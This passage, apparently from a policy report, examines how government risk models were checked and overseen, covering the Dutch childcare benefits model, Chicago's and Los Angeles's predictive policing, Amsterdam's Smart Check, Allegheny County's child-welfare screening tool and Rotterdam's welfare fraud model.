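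The ministry says this pattern arises partly because people on low incomes receive the largest benefits, but it does not rule out bias. A high score did not always lead to a check, so the office later analysed the people whom officials had reviewed since 2014. It found that single people, low earners and people without Dutch nationality were similarly over-represented. The first analysis needed only one month's scores, and staff could have done it at any time since 2013.

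The office was more careful with the model's intended successor. In September 2021 it decided to pilot the new method on 500 housing benefit applications and evaluate the pilot before deciding on wider use. Under this method, officials know why they have received a case and tell the applicant the reason.

### What each check missed

The first warning came in 2013, the model's first year, when the deputy national ombudsman questioned the citizenship indicator. After hearing the office's explanation, the deputy ombudsman replied that the risk rules were not discriminatory in design but could be discriminatory in effect. No one measured that effect until six years later.

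The ombudsman's office reported on the benefit again in 2017, this time on the cases of 232 families. It criticised the tax administration's harshness and recommended compensation, but the report was not binding and, according to Amnesty International, the government ignored it. In March that year Sandra Palmen, a legal adviser at the benefits office, had written internally that the office had wronged parents in one fraud investigation and should compensate them. Her managers did not act on this. Both warnings concerned the treatment of parents whom fraud investigators had singled out, and neither would have exposed the model.

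In February 2018 the ombudsman opened an inquiry into the risk profiles. The benefits office replied that a second nationality or a migration background was not a reason for selection. That was true of the model, but the model did score people on whether they had Dutch nationality. The ombudsman dropped the inquiry that December.

In April 2017 the data protection authority received a tip that the benefits office was recording second nationalities and perhaps using nationality to choose whom to check. That July, the tax administration told the authority that it held no data on Dutch applicants' second nationalities and did not use nationality as a selection criterion. The director of the benefits office conceded in April 2019 that these statements were incorrect or incomplete. The authority published its findings in July 2020, more than three years after the tip and eight months after the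 model's last run.

Of the 26,054 childcare reviews that the model triggered between 2014 and 2019, only 1,619 led to a formal objection and 206 to an appeal in court. Parents who appealed faced the all-or-nothing rule, which the Council of State, the highest court for benefit disputes, upheld until October 2019. Judges considered whether a parent had met the conditions, which did not require asking why the office had selected that parent. Parents did not know that a model had selected them, so they could hardly raise the issue.

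Parliament had passed the law and pressed for its enforcement, but it had little information with which to check the model. The earliest briefing on risk models listed by the state secretary took place on 2 July 2020, seven years after the model was first run.

While the benefits model was running, the Netherlands Court of Audit examined two other risk models at the tax administration, both used to select tax returns for checks. *Tax and Customs Administration books good results using risk models*, published in June 2019, reported that the VAT refund model had raised the share of checked returns with errors from 17 to 34 per cent and brought in about €60 million a year. The income tax model was less effective because it could not identify where in a return the error was. The auditors found no sign of unethical profiling or of inspectors checking certain groups more often.

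These findings may well have been right for the two models, but the audit did not cover the model that did score people on citizenship and income. A reader could easily have taken the findings as reassurance about the whole tax administration. The court recommended common standards for such models and later surveyed algorithms across central government.

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation, which took effect in May 2018, provided another check by requiring an assessment of risky uses of personal data. The benefits office had no adequate assessment for the model, and this was the formal reason for shutting it down in July 2020. The office adopted the assessment in March 2021, more than a year after it last ran the model.

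### What the inquiries concluded

The data protection authority's report, *Belastingdienst/Toeslagen: De verwerking van de nationaliteit van aanvragers van kinderopvangtoeslag* (Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, 2020), found three unlawful practices. The office had kept second nationalities it did not need, used citizenship in the model, and used nationality to look for organised fraud. The authority judged the last two to be discriminatory as well. A foreign applicant's right to the benefit depends on lawful residence, but the model used citizenship, which is a cruder measure, and had no indicator for lawful residence.

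The authority fined the tax administration €2.75 million over these practices in 2021. According to Nextens, a Dutch tax publisher, the fine was formally addressed to the Minister of Finance, who is responsible for the data. In 2022 the authority imposed another fine of €3.7 million over the administration's register of suspected fraud.

Amnesty International went further than the authority and called the use of the model racial profiling. It argued that the authority had applied the wrong test by looking at whether the office processed data on ethnicity. Under human rights law, it said, the test is whether the office treated people of different origins differently without good reason. Amnesty also objected that neither officials nor parents could see how the model calculated a score, and called for a ban on self-learning algorithms in government decisions that affect people's rights.

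The parliamentary inquiries dealt mainly with the wider system. The first reported in December 2020 that parents had suffered an "unprecedented injustice" and blamed lawmakers and judges as well as the tax administration. The cabinet resigned a month later. A second inquiry, into government fraud policy in general, reported in February 2024 and again found fault with all three branches of the state.

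Estimates of the number of victims have grown. Around the time of the first inquiry, the usual figure was 26,000 parents. By mid-2021, according to Amnesty International, 42,000 had come forward and 19,000 of them had received at least €30,000, the minimum the government had promised every parent it had wrongly accused. The government also announced payments for about 70,000 children. Disputes between agencies and changing political demands slowed compensation, and officials warned in 2021 that some families would wait years. Amnesty objected mainly that the fixed sum included nothing for discrimination.

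### How much of the harm came from the model

The Ministerie van Financiën attributes the scandal mainly to what happened after the model selected people, although popular accounts often blame a biased algorithm. The ministry says the model did not decide who was entitled to benefits, and that being selected was dangerous because officials then applied the law too strictly. Even Amnesty International, the model's harshest critic, calls it a "small but important" part of the scandal.

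The compensation office's figures suggest that the model played a limited role. The model selected 20,022 people for a childcare review between 2014 and 2019, and the office later recognised 4,451 of them as victims, some provisionally. Since 19,000 parents had received compensation by mid-2021, these figures imply that the model selected fewer than a quarter of the victims in those years. The rest came to the office's attention in other ways.

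When the CAF, a team that investigated organisers of fraud, suspected a childcare agency, officials could review all the parents who used it. In one case a tip about 120 to 150 people of Ghanaian nationality led officials to request data on all 6,047 Ghanaian applicants. Staff also kept a watchlist by hand, and anyone on it faced a manual review of every application or change. A separate procedure picked out all childcare awards above a certain amount.

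The model and the manual work were partly connected, however. The ministry says that the CAF's cases did not come from the model, and the data protection authority's evidence is consistent with this. But the authority also found that the CAF sometimes looked up risk scores to see whether a tip involved many high-scoring applicants. Staff also trained the model on the outcomes of watchlist reviews.

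The office used the same kind of model for housing benefit, which allows a rough comparison. Officials stopped the benefit in 39 per cent of reviews under both schemes, and the average cut was similar, at 43 per cent for housing and 45 per cent for childcare. In euros, the average cut was €896 for housing and €4,488 for childcare, mainly because childcare awards were much larger. Some of these cuts were correct, so the figures measure how much recipients could lose in a review rather than the injustice done.

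The model also predicted overpayment poorly, even by the office's strict standard. In 37 per cent of the childcare reviews, officials left the benefit unchanged or raised it. Those parents may have lost no money in the end, but some had waited months for payment, and the office had selected them in a discriminatory way whatever the outcome.

The all-or-nothing rule probably caused most of the financial damage, while the model helped determine which families were affected. The parents in the example above would have owed €180 if the office had kept the model but demanded repayment in proportion to the error. Without the model, parents on the watchlist or at a suspected agency would still have faced demands for the full amount under the rule.

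## Field trials and later inspections of predictive policing

Predictive policing uses statistical forecasts to decide where officers patrol or whom they watch. Unlike Robodebt and the Dutch benefits model, it began with independent tests that could later have been repeated. In the early 2010s, police in Chicago, Los Angeles and Shreveport, Louisiana, let researchers measure the effect of the forecasts, and the Los Angeles and Shreveport studies used random assignment to make the comparison fair. Chicago then replaced its model several times, and Los Angeles spread its programmes across the city. When inspectors examined these two forces years later, they found out-of-date scores, untested models and crime figures that could not show whether the programmes worked.

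### Places and people

A place-based system divides a city into small areas and ranks them by the chance of a crime there, often in the next shift. A person-based system ranks individuals by the chance that they will commit a crime or become the victim of one. Most systems are place-based. *Person-Based Predictive Policing*, Hollywood's slides for a workshop at the US National Academies, listed only three American examples of person-based systems, in Chicago, Los Angeles and Pasco County, Florida.

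A forecast has no effect until officers act on it, and even a large gain in accuracy may not help them much. In *Predictions put into practice*, Saunders, Hunt and Hollywood (2016) imagine a model that identifies 6 future killers in every 100,000 people, where the old method identified 1. Accuracy would improve by 500 per cent, but the police would have to reach all 100,000 people to prevent at most six homicides. A test of predictive policing therefore has to measure both how often the forecasts are right and what happens after officers receive them.

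### Chicago's first list

The Illinois Institute of Technology built the model behind Chicago's Strategic Subject List with federal money, and the police began using it in August 2012. The first version was based on research showing that people are at greater risk of homicide if they have been arrested with someone who was later killed. A person had a first-degree link if police had arrested them together with a future homicide victim, and a second-degree link if the connection ran through one other person. The model added up five years of links, gave recent ones more weight, and raised the estimated risk faster as links accumulated. It estimated some people's risk at thousands of times that of the general public. The developers did not trust figures that high and capped the score at "500+".

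Police headquarters adjusted the ranking using its own intelligence and, on 26 March 2013, sent district commanders a list of 426 people, telling them to act on it but giving them little idea how. Saunders, Hunt and Hollywood, of the research organisation RAND, sat in on 48 presentations at the meetings where police leaders question commanders about crime. In more than two-thirds of them, nobody mentioned the list. Most districts told officers to contact the people on the list, at home or when they happened to see them. Only one of the 22 districts sent a commander and a charity worker to warn people of their risk and offer help.

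The department refused to select people for the list at random, so Saunders and colleagues had to build a comparison group afterwards. Some people with high scores were not on the list, partly because headquarters had left them out and partly because each district had a quota. The researchers started with 17,754 unlisted people who had at least one link to a homicide victim, and gave the most weight to those who resembled the listed people in age, arrest record and risk score. The weighted group had an effective sample size of about 273. The listed people still had somewhat higher risk scores, and the analysis adjusted for this difference.

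Over the following year, people on the list were neither more nor less likely than the comparison group to become victims of a shooting or homicide. Homicides across the city fell by an estimated 3.9 a month from April 2013, but the decline had begun before the list existed. When the researchers repeated the analysis as if the list had started in each of the six previous months, they found a drop of at least 4.1 every time. Three of the 405 people killed in Chicago that year were on the list.

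People on the list were 2.88 times as likely as the comparison group to be arrested for a shooting, although this meant only nine people. They also had more recorded contact with police, but that did not explain the arrests. Police staff suggested that detectives looked through the list for suspects after a shooting. The list may therefore have helped to solve crimes, though it had no measurable effect on preventing them. Another possibility is that headquarters had picked people its officers already suspected. The researchers could match people on their arrest records but not on what officers privately knew, and they accepted that their method reduces this kind of bias but does not remove it.

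### Five more versions

The study appeared on 12 August 2016. The police replied five days later in *CPD Welcomes the Opportunity to Comment on Recently Published RAND Review* (2016). They accepted that the programme had shown no benefit in its first months but called the findings "now outdated". They said version 5 was already in use and was more than three times as accurate as version 1. It no longer used links to homicide victims and relied on a person's own recent history, such as how often they had been shot or arrested for violence.

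The police were right that RAND's findings were out of date because the model had changed. The study was published almost three and a half years after the first list, which gave the developers plenty of time to rebuild the model. But the delay also left the department without independent evidence for the new version. The department cited "repeated quantitative evaluations" of the model's accuracy without saying who had carried them out.

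Chicago's inspector general, who investigates city departments, later looked for those evaluations. In its *Advisory Concerning the Chicago Police Department's Predictive Risk Models* (2020), the office reported that neither the police nor RAND had evaluated versions 2 to 5. A federal grant extension had required a quantitative evaluation of versions 5 and 6. The police may have meant tests by the model's developers, since Saunders and colleagues mention a figure from the Illinois Institute of Technology that 29 per cent of the 400 people ranked highest by a later version became involved in gun violence within 18 months.

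| Version | Period | Outside evaluation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | From August 2012 | RAND measured the effect of the list, but not the model's accuracy |
| 2 to 4 | Before August 2016 | None |
| 5 | In use by August 2016 | None |
| 6 | January to November 2019 | RAND's planned study turned to a different programme |

Version 6 was renamed the Crime and Victimization Risk Model and sorted people into tiers instead of giving them scores. RAND was supposed to evaluate it, but according to Hollywood the police never worked out what officers should do with the results. The police stopped work on the model and asked RAND to study their real-time crime centres instead, where staff watch cameras and other data from a district as events unfold. That study, *Real-Time Crime Centers in Chicago* (Agniel, Woods and colleagues, 2019), came out a month after the police had shut the risk model down. Outside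 evaluators tested whether the forecasts reduced violence only once in seven years and six versions, on version 1.

### What Chicago's inspector general found

The police had stopped updating the scores in August 2016, the same month they told the public how much the model had improved. The scores did not change until version 6 replaced them on 9 January 2019. People first arrested in September 2016 therefore had no score for more than two years, even if their situation became more dangerous, and people who had stayed out of trouble kept their old scores. Such delays matter a good deal in a model of gun violence because a single shooting can put a victim's friends at risk of retaliation within days. Hollywood called the assessments time-critical and noted that the Chicago models ran only every few months or years.

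By July 2018 the software had scored 399,412 people, far more than the 426 on the first list, because the model covered everyone arrested at least once in a four-year period, including for minor offences. Most of them had low scores and probably never heard from the police as a result. The public could not find out whom the police did contact. Upturn (2017), an American group that studies technology and justice, had asked whether the real list contained 426, 1,400 or 30,000 names. The model also left out gunshot victims whom police had never arrested, although the programme was supposed to help potential victims.

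Any sworn officer could look up a score, and nobody checked why. From March 2015 officers began writing scores into arrest reports. Senior staff told the inspector general that no outside agency had access, but the county sheriff had been receiving scores under a signed agreement since July 2015, and prosecutors sometimes received them too. A person whose score led to a police warning visit could face tougher charges at their next arrest. The model counted arrests whether or not they ended in a conviction, so an arrest for something the person had not done could lead to the visit and then to the tougher charges.

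Chicago officers also misunderstood the scores. The only training material for commanders described version 3 and was wrong about how version 5 worked. One district commander guessed that about 95 per cent of people with a score were gang members or associates, but police records confirmed gang membership for only 16.3 per cent. Similarly, in England, an evaluation from the West Midlands Police and Crime Commissioner (2023) describes officers who had to use a new harm score for offenders without enough training or written guidance. They complained that it rated far too many people as high-risk and missed others who should have been on the list.

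The programme ended mainly because the police department had not planned how to continue it after its grants, which totalled $3.8 million, ran out. The last grant was due to expire in September 2019. In January of that year the department still had no plan to pay for the model or run it without the Illinois Institute of Technology, and by August it had not obtained a copy of the algorithm. The department switched the programme off on 1 November. The Chicago Office of Inspector General did not publish its findings until January 2020, so it could only offer lessons for a future model.

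Chicago later faced more thorough scrutiny than the Dutch benefits office did in its model's first years. That scrutiny came too late to change how the police used version 5. Anyone who checked the date of the last calculation would have seen that the scores were stale, but no one in the department was responsible for checking it.

### The Los Angeles trial

In Los Angeles the best trial concerned places. Mohler, Short and colleagues (2015), in *Randomized controlled field trials of predictive policing*, tested an algorithm adapted from models of earthquake aftershocks. The idea is that some places always have more crime than others, and that a burglary also raises the risk of another one nearby for a while. The algorithm divides the city into boxes 150 metres square and calculates the expected rate of crime in each:

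λ(t) = μ + Σ θω e^(−ω(t − tᵢ))

Here μ is the box's long-run rate, estimated from the past year of crime reports. The sum adds a temporary increase for each earlier crime in the box, which occurred at time tᵢ. Each crime sets off θ further crimes on average, and ω controls how quickly the added risk fades.

Suppose a box normally has 0.01 burglaries a day, θ is 0.2 and ω is 0.1 per day (these numbers are invented). A burglary adds 0.2 × 0.1, or 0.02, so the expected rate triples to 0.03 a day. The extra risk halves after a week and is almost gone after a month. Every day the software ranked all the boxes and mapped the top 20 for each shift.

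The trial ran in three police divisions between November 2011 and January 2013. Each day a crime analyst chose 20 boxes per shift using the department's usual methods, and the algorithm chose its own 20. A random draw then decided which map officers received for the next 24 hours. The two maps looked identical, and neither the officers nor their commanders knew there were two sources. Over 510 days, the same officers worked the same streets under both methods, which allowed a fair comparison.

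The algorithm's boxes contained 1.4 to 2.2 times as much crime as the analysts' boxes, a range that includes a separate test in Kent, England. Patrols using the algorithm's map reduced crime by an average of 7.4 per cent. Patrols using the analysts' map had less than half that effect, and the result was not statistically significant.

The first finding is stronger than the second. The 7.4 per cent comes from the relationship between crime and the time officers spent in the boxes, and the random draw decided which map they received but not how long they stayed. On busy nights there is more crime and officers have less time to spend in the boxes, which could make patrols look more effective than they are. The analysts' days provide a partial check because the same distortion would affect them, but a significant result on one set of days and a non-significant result on the other does not prove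 that the two effects differ.

The team also had an interest in the outcome. Saunders and colleagues point out that developers of predictive policing software co-wrote the paper, and so did an employee of each participating police force. The random draw and the identical maps guard against much of the bias this could cause, but they don't replace a repeat of the trial by researchers with no commercial interest in the software.

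### What happened after the trial

The Los Angeles police later used PredPol, a commercial product that grew out of this research. They also ran their own programme, LASER, which aimed to reduce gun violence and combined hot-spot patrols with a list of "chronic offenders" in each area. An analyst gave people points, for example five for gang membership and five for being on parole or probation, and put the 12 highest scorers on the list. LASER began in one area in 2011. By 2018 it covered 16 of the department's 21 areas, and the other five were due to follow.

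The civilian board that oversees the department ordered a review in August 2018, after community groups raised concerns. In *Review of Selected Los Angeles Police Department Data-Driven Policing Strategies* (2019), the board's inspector general found that areas chose and recorded chronic offenders in quite different ways because the department had no detailed rules or central oversight. Most people on the lists had little or no contact with police, and officers often reported that they could not find them. When the database recorded a stop or an arrest, the inspector general usually could not tell whether LASER had led to it.

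For the place-based programmes, the department had good systems for tracking how long officers spent in each target area, but automatic and manual entries disagreed, and much of the recorded time came from vehicles that were out of service or only driving through. These faults affected the data needed to confirm the trial's result, because the effect Mohler and colleagues reported depended on patrol time.

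Crime had fallen overall as police presence increased, but the pattern was mixed across areas and quarters. The Los Angeles Police Commission Office of the Inspector General warned against drawing strong conclusions because it could not separate the programmes' effects from other influences on crime. Random assignment had solved this problem during the trial, but the comparison ended once officers used the software's map every day.

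The Los Angeles Times (2019) reported that the inspector general could not determine whether PredPol had helped to reduce crime. Several years of routine use had produced less usable evidence than the 14-month trial, so the finding does not show that PredPol failed. According to Courthouse News, the department told reporters that it would stop collecting information on the people it considered most likely to offend. It ended LASER in 2019 and dropped PredPol in 2020.

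### Trials in other places

In 2012, a year after the first patrols in the Los Angeles trial, police in Shreveport tested the same basic idea with a different model, which their own staff had built to forecast property crime in areas the size of a city block. RAND evaluated the experiment. The researchers paired similar districts and chose one of each pair at random to receive maps of the predicted blocks. Both groups received money for overtime, and the comparison districts spent it on patrols in places with recent property crime. Property crime did not fall further in the districts with forecasts than in the comparison districts.

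Saunders and colleagues list several possible reasons why the Shreveport trial detected no benefit. The forecasts may have added nothing to an ordinary map of recent crime. Some districts did not carry out the programme as planned, and the experiment may have been too small to detect a modest benefit. The Shreveport result therefore does not invalidate the Los Angeles result, but it makes it risky to assume that any city buying similar software will get the same benefit.

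Small numbers of crimes are a problem for nearly all such trials. If a district expects 100 burglaries during a test, chance alone will often move the total by ten in either direction, which is more than a 7.4 per cent effect would. A simple comparison of two groups would need almost 3,000 crimes in each to have a good chance of detecting an effect that small, and more if crimes cluster. Ratcliffe (2020) reported a randomised trial of predictive patrols in Philadelphia and described how hard it was to forecast and prevent crime in small areas. Taylor and Ratcliffe (2020), in *Was the pope to blame?*, discussed the lack of statistical power in trials on this scale.

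Even a large, well-run trial has a narrow scope. Mohler and colleagues compared one version of an algorithm with a few analysts in three divisions. They sized the boxes to match a city block in one division, Foothill, and used the same size in the other two. Another department may have longer blocks, better analysts, less reliable crime reports or officers with no free time to patrol the boxes. A short trial also cannot show whether officers will still follow the maps after five years, or what the forecasts will look like once the software has been learning from the results of patrols it directed.

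In 2023 the news organisation The Markup examined predictive policing software in ordinary use in Plainfield, New Jersey. It compared about 23,600 predictions from Geolitica, formerly called PredPol, with reported crime. The predictions almost never matched a reported crime, according to a summary by the R Street Institute, an American think tank.

The hit rate is low partly because burglaries are rare. In the invented example above, a burglary tripled the risk in a box to 0.03 a day. That forecast is correct and useful, but on about 97 days in 100 no burglary will follow. Judging the software fairly would require counting how many crimes fell in boxes chosen by an analyst, or at random, over the same period. The Plainfield count does show how little an officer could expect to find in any given box. Journalists made the count, although the police had both the predictions and the crime reports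 and could have compared them at any time.

### How patrols change the data

Crime data depend partly on where the police go. If officers record more offences in places the software sends them to, the software then rates those places as even riskier, which researchers call a feedback loop.

In a hypothetical example, two neighbourhoods each have 100 drug offences a month. Police normally record 10 per cent of offences, and 20 per cent where they patrol more. In the first month they happen to record 11 offences in the first neighbourhood and 10 in the second, so the software sends the extra patrol to the first. The next month they record 20 there and 10 in the second. The records now seem to be strong evidence that the first neighbourhood has twice as many offences, although the true numbers are equal, so the software keeps sending the patrol back there.

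Ordinary monitoring could easily miss this. A manager who checked the forecasts against police records would find that two-thirds of recorded offences took place where the software had predicted, and might conclude that it was working well. Mohler and colleagues avoided this problem when they measured accuracy. They scored the algorithm on days when officers were using the analysts' map, and vice versa, and in Kent they gave officers neither set of predictions. A department could do the same after roll-out by withholding a random share of predictions from its patrols, but some high-risk places would then go without extra officers.

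But patrols can also reduce recorded burglaries by deterring burglars. The software then lowers its estimate for a place that is quiet only because officers are there. The model in the Los Angeles trial did not account for police intervention, so a successful patrol could make the original forecast look wrong.

Which effect is larger depends on the type of crime. Victims usually report burglaries and stolen cars themselves, so those records depend less on where officers patrol. Drug and weapons offences are recorded mostly because police look for them. The inspector general's findings suggest that the first kind of loop was weak in Los Angeles, at least through patrols of the target areas, because officers spent little time in most of them and seldom started a stop or search there.

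The risk was greater in Chicago. Version 5 raised a person's score for arrests involving drugs, weapons or violence, and the program's definition of success included correctly predicting who would commit a shooting. If detectives consulted the list when they needed a suspect, some people would be arrested because they were on it, and the developers could then count those arrests as correct predictions. This makes the claimed 29 per cent success rate hard to interpret. A count of gunshot victims would be a safer measure, because a detective looking up someone's score doesn't cause that person to be shot.

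### The police case for continuing

Police leaders had reasonable arguments for keeping these programmes. A department has to send its patrols somewhere, and without a forecast it would rely on an officer's hunch or last month's crime map. Michel Moore, then chief of the Los Angeles police, told the police commission in 2019 that the city needed location-based strategies to make good use of limited staff. He rejected the criticism that PredPol unfairly targeted Black and Latino neighbourhoods.

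Concentrating patrols in high-crime places tends to reduce crime. In one Philadelphia experiment, cited by Mohler and colleagues, areas with foot patrols for 16 hours a day, five days a week, had 23 per cent fewer crimes than similar areas without them. This is good evidence for hot-spot patrols, but an analyst with a map can also find hot spots. The case for buying predictive software therefore depends on how much it improves on that analyst's work. Trials in Shreveport and Los Angeles tested this, with conflicting results.

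In its reply to RAND, the Chicago Police Department argued that any serious attempt to reduce violence has to identify the people most likely to be involved in it. It added that no version of its model had used race, gender or neighbourhood. Leaving out race does not prevent unequal results, because arrests can reflect where police patrol and whom they stop. The ACLU of Illinois, a civil liberties group, objected that people of colour made up a disproportionate share of those in the database. It also called the models ineffective. RAND did not go that far, because it had studied only what officers did with the first version.

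Later work suggests the police were right about the forecasting itself. Heller, Jakubowski and colleagues (2022), in *Machine Learning Can Predict Shooting Victimization Well Enough to Help Prevent It*, trained a new model on Chicago police records for almost 644,000 people. Of the 500 people it ranked most at risk, nearly 13 per cent became shooting victims within 18 months. That rate is probably high enough to justify offering all 500 a job or a counsellor.

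The scores would not justify treating the 500 people as suspects, because about 435 of them were not shot in that time, and being at risk of getting shot is not evidence of planning to shoot someone. Saunders and colleagues made the same distinction about errors in general, noting that a false alarm does little harm if it leads to an offer of help but great harm if it leads to surveillance or a harsher charge. Chicago used the same scores for both purposes, so even if the model had been accurate, someone would have needed to keep checking what officers did with it.

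## Pilots that were stopped and systems that stayed under study

Robodebt, the Dutch benefits model and Chicago's list are well known because they went wrong, and an account based only on them would make oversight look worse than it is. Amsterdam cancelled a welfare model after a live pilot. Allegheny County in Pennsylvania hired outside researchers to study its child-welfare tool before staff started using it. Rotterdam suspended a welfare fraud model in the months after the city's audit office criticised it. In London, the police let two academics observe trials of live facial recognition, then disputed the academics' findings.

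### Amsterdam's Smart Check

When someone applies for welfare in Amsterdam, a caseworker reads the application and decides whether to have it investigated. Investigators can demand bank records and visit homes unannounced, and in more than half of these cases they find nothing wrong. In 2019 the city began designing Smart Check, a model meant to send investigators fewer people and uncover more errors. Journalists from Lighthouse Reports, MIT Technology Review and the Dutch newspaper Trouw later obtained several versions of the model and data on its results, and they tell the story in Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025). According to Trouw's *Amsterdam Wanted To Use AI To Make Social Assistance Fairer* (2025), the city also hoped to keep people out of debt, since applicants who receive too much must pay it back.

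The model scored each application on 15 characteristics, such as the applicant's assets and any earlier benefits. The city left out gender and nationality, and avoided postcodes because they can stand in for ethnicity. Its data protection officer, a city privacy commission and the consultancy Deloitte all approved the project. The Participation Council, a 15-member committee that represents people on benefits, objected and persuaded the city to drop age and use fewer variables. In March 2022 the council still called for an end to the experiment, arguing that the algorithm was disproportionate when only about 3 per cent of applications were fraudulent.

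The city first tested Smart Check on applications from April 2021 to March 2022. Investigators rechecked the applications it flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. According to Lighthouse Reports' published methodology, the model was about 30 per cent more likely to wrongly flag a non-Dutch applicant than a Dutch one, and almost twice as likely to wrongly flag an applicant with a non-Western nationality as one with a Western nationality. The city also tested its caseworkers, which agencies rarely do, and found that they, by contrast, wrongly picked out women and Dutch nationals more often.

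Which group the model looked biased against depended on the measure. It wrongly flagged 177 of every 1,000 non-Dutch applicants and 137 of every 1,000 Dutch applicants. Amsterdam relied on this comparison because it wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly. But the model also flagged more non-Dutch applicants in total, 530 per 1,000 against 346. As a result, 40 per cent of the flags against Dutch applicants were wrong, compared with 33 per cent for non-Dutch applicants, which made the model unfair to the Dutch by this second measure.

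To correct the bias, the city changed how much weight each past case had in training. It gave less weight to non-Western applicants whose applications had deserved investigation and more to those whose applications had not, and did the reverse for Western applicants. Afterwards, the two groups were wrongly flagged at nearly the same rate, but the gap between them in the share of flags that were wrong grew. In internal tests, the model was also 20 per cent more accurate than the caseworkers.

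The live pilot in 2023 covered nearly 1,600 applications. It ran from April to July according to *Researchworthiness*, the city's entry in a government database called the Algorithm Register, and from June to August according to Lighthouse Reports. Smart Check sent more people to investigators than caseworkers had, and was no better at choosing them. It was 22 per cent more likely to wrongly flag a woman than a man, and it now wrongly flagged Dutch nationals more often than other applicants. Lighthouse Reports also found a bias against parents, which the city had not tested for.

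Investigations probably increased because the city had set the cut-off score too low. More than half of the cases in the training data had deserved investigation, while caseworkers normally flagged only about 7 per cent of people. The city could have fixed this by raising the cut-off. The reversed bias is harder to explain, and some of it may have been chance. Suppose half of the 1,600 applicants were women and the model wrongly flagged 15 per cent of all applicants, close to its rate in the earlier test. A 22 per cent gap would then mean that 132 women and 108 men were wrongly flagged. Even a model that treated both groups alike would produce a gap that large about one time in ten.

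Unlike the earlier test, the pilot also gave the city no way to compare the model's screening with the caseworkers'. Lighthouse Reports says the model fully replaced the caseworkers' first screening, while the Pulitzer Center article says a person reviewed each application alongside the model. The city's register entry fits the first account better. It describes an enforcement officer checking flags the model had already raised, which gives no independent judgement to compare with the model's.

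Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, wanted about 12 more months of testing. His request was reasonable because there were so few cases, but more testing would have exposed more real applicants to needless investigations. In November 2023 Rutger Groot Wassink, the city official in charge of social affairs, stopped the pilot. He later told the city council that he would have found it very hard to justify a pilot in which the algorithm showed "enormous bias". The city estimates it spent about €535,000 on the project.

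Amsterdam then went back to relying on its caseworkers, although its own tests had found them biased against women and Dutch nationals. It had examined them closely only because it needed a comparison for the model. By mid-2025 the city had several times postponed a promised report on human bias in the welfare process. Its register entry for the model, last changed in September 2025, still includes the pre-pilot claims that the model treats groups more equally than staff do and chooses cases better.

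### The Allegheny Family Screening Tool

In Allegheny County, call screeners decide whether a report of child abuse or neglect needs an investigation. Since August 2016 they have used the Allegheny Family Screening Tool, which estimates from county records how likely a child is to enter foster care later. The county invited bids for an outside evaluation in December 2015 and hired a Stanford University team early the next year, according to Allegheny County's *Impact Evaluation Summary of the Allegheny Family Screening Tool* (2019). The evaluators started before the tool was in use and were still studying it after its use had become routine.

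Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince (2019), in *Impact Evaluation of a Predictive Risk Modeling Tool*, counted a screener's decision to investigate as accurate if it led to further action, and a decision not to investigate as accurate if nobody reported the child again within two months. They found that decisions to investigate had become more accurate and that the gap in how often the county opened cases for Black and white children had narrowed.

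The Child Welfare Monitor blog post *Using algorithms in child welfare* gives a less favourable account of the same evaluation. The number of children whom screeners accurately left uninvestigated fell slightly, and a downward trend in the share of reports investigated stopped. The post calls the results somewhat disappointing for people who had hoped for a larger gain in accuracy. It also stresses that the study found no "large or consistent" differences in outcomes across racial groups, which gave no support to critics who had feared the tool would widen racial disparities. The two accounts differ mostly in emphasis, and readers can check both against the full report, which the county published.

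Both of the study's tests have a weakness. The first partly measures agreement between screeners and their colleagues, because county staff decide whether to take further action. The second can miss children who are still in danger but whom nobody reports again. Hospital records avoid the first problem, because doctors create them independently of the child-welfare office. In 2020 Vaithianathan, Putnam-Hornstein and colleagues compared risk scores with hospital visits for injuries, using 83,311 reports made before the tool was in use. Because the reports predate the tool, this comparison tests the score but not the decisions screeners make with it.

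Allegheny County introduced a second version in December 2018, partly because of the evaluation's findings, according to its *Developing Predictive Risk Models to Support Child Maltreatment Hotline Screening Decisions* (2019). The full report on version 1 came out the following spring, so it was already out of date, as RAND's study of Chicago's first list had been when it was published. But the developers had acted on the results before publication, and the county then commissioned another study.

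That study, *Impact Evaluation of a Predictive Risk Modeling Tool for Allegheny County* (Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince, 2023), also followed longer-term outcomes, including repeat reports and the removal of children from their homes. Allegheny County's *Impact Evaluation of the Allegheny Family Screening Tool* (2023) reports that differences between Black and white children shrank, with "suggestive evidence" that the difference in removals had disappeared. This is a stronger claim about race than the first evaluation supported. The county presents two other 2023 studies as consistent with it: one applied a different method to county data, and the other was a randomised trial of a predictive tool. But the county changed its policies and practices when it introduced the tool, so the Stanford studies cannot show how much of the improvement came from the score.

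The county commissioned or published much more than these two studies. Allegheny County's page on the system, *Allegheny Family Screening Tool*, lists a 2018 evaluation of how staff put the tool into practice and an ethical analysis that found it appropriate, along with the county's formal response. The county chose the evaluators and the main questions, which is a reason for some caution. But it kept paying for studies that could embarrass it and published results that were only partly favourable.

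### Rotterdam's welfare fraud model

From January 2017, Rotterdam used a model to rank its roughly 30,000 welfare recipients by the risk that they were receiving money unlawfully. Each year it called in about 1,000 of the highest scorers for investigation. The city rebuilt the model annually, so the version changed at least four times before the city stopped using it.

Rotterdam could judge the model because it also selected some recipients at random. About 21 per cent of those people had broken a rule, deliberately or not. The model was only 50 per cent more accurate than random selection, according to internal documents that Lighthouse Reports obtained in a separate investigation published in 2023. On those figures, about 32 of every 100 people the model selected would have broken a rule. The code also included a script to test whether the model selected too many people of a particular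 gender, age, district or relationship status. The city confirmed that it had not used the script.

In April 2021 the local audit office, Rekenkamer Rotterdam, reported in *Gekleurde technologie* that the city had no guidelines for evaluating algorithms and did not check whether they outperformed older methods. It warned that the fraud model could produce biased results, for example by using low literacy as a stand-in for other characteristics, and that recipients could not find out how the model had contributed to their selection. The city accepted all six of the office's recommendations. Within days the trade union FNV and the civil rights group Platform Burgerrechten (2021) asked the city council to stop profiling residents until it was clear whether this was lawful.

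Lighthouse Reports dates Rotterdam's suspension of the model to mid-2021, while the city's Algorithm Register entry, *Re-examining benefit recipients*, gives February 2022 as the end date. Rotterdam says its own tests found bias that it could not remove, even after changing the variables four times. The audit probably added pressure, but the city's account makes it hard to say how much. The Pulitzer Center article credits the 2023 journalism with forcing the suspension. That cannot be right, because the model was already out of use.

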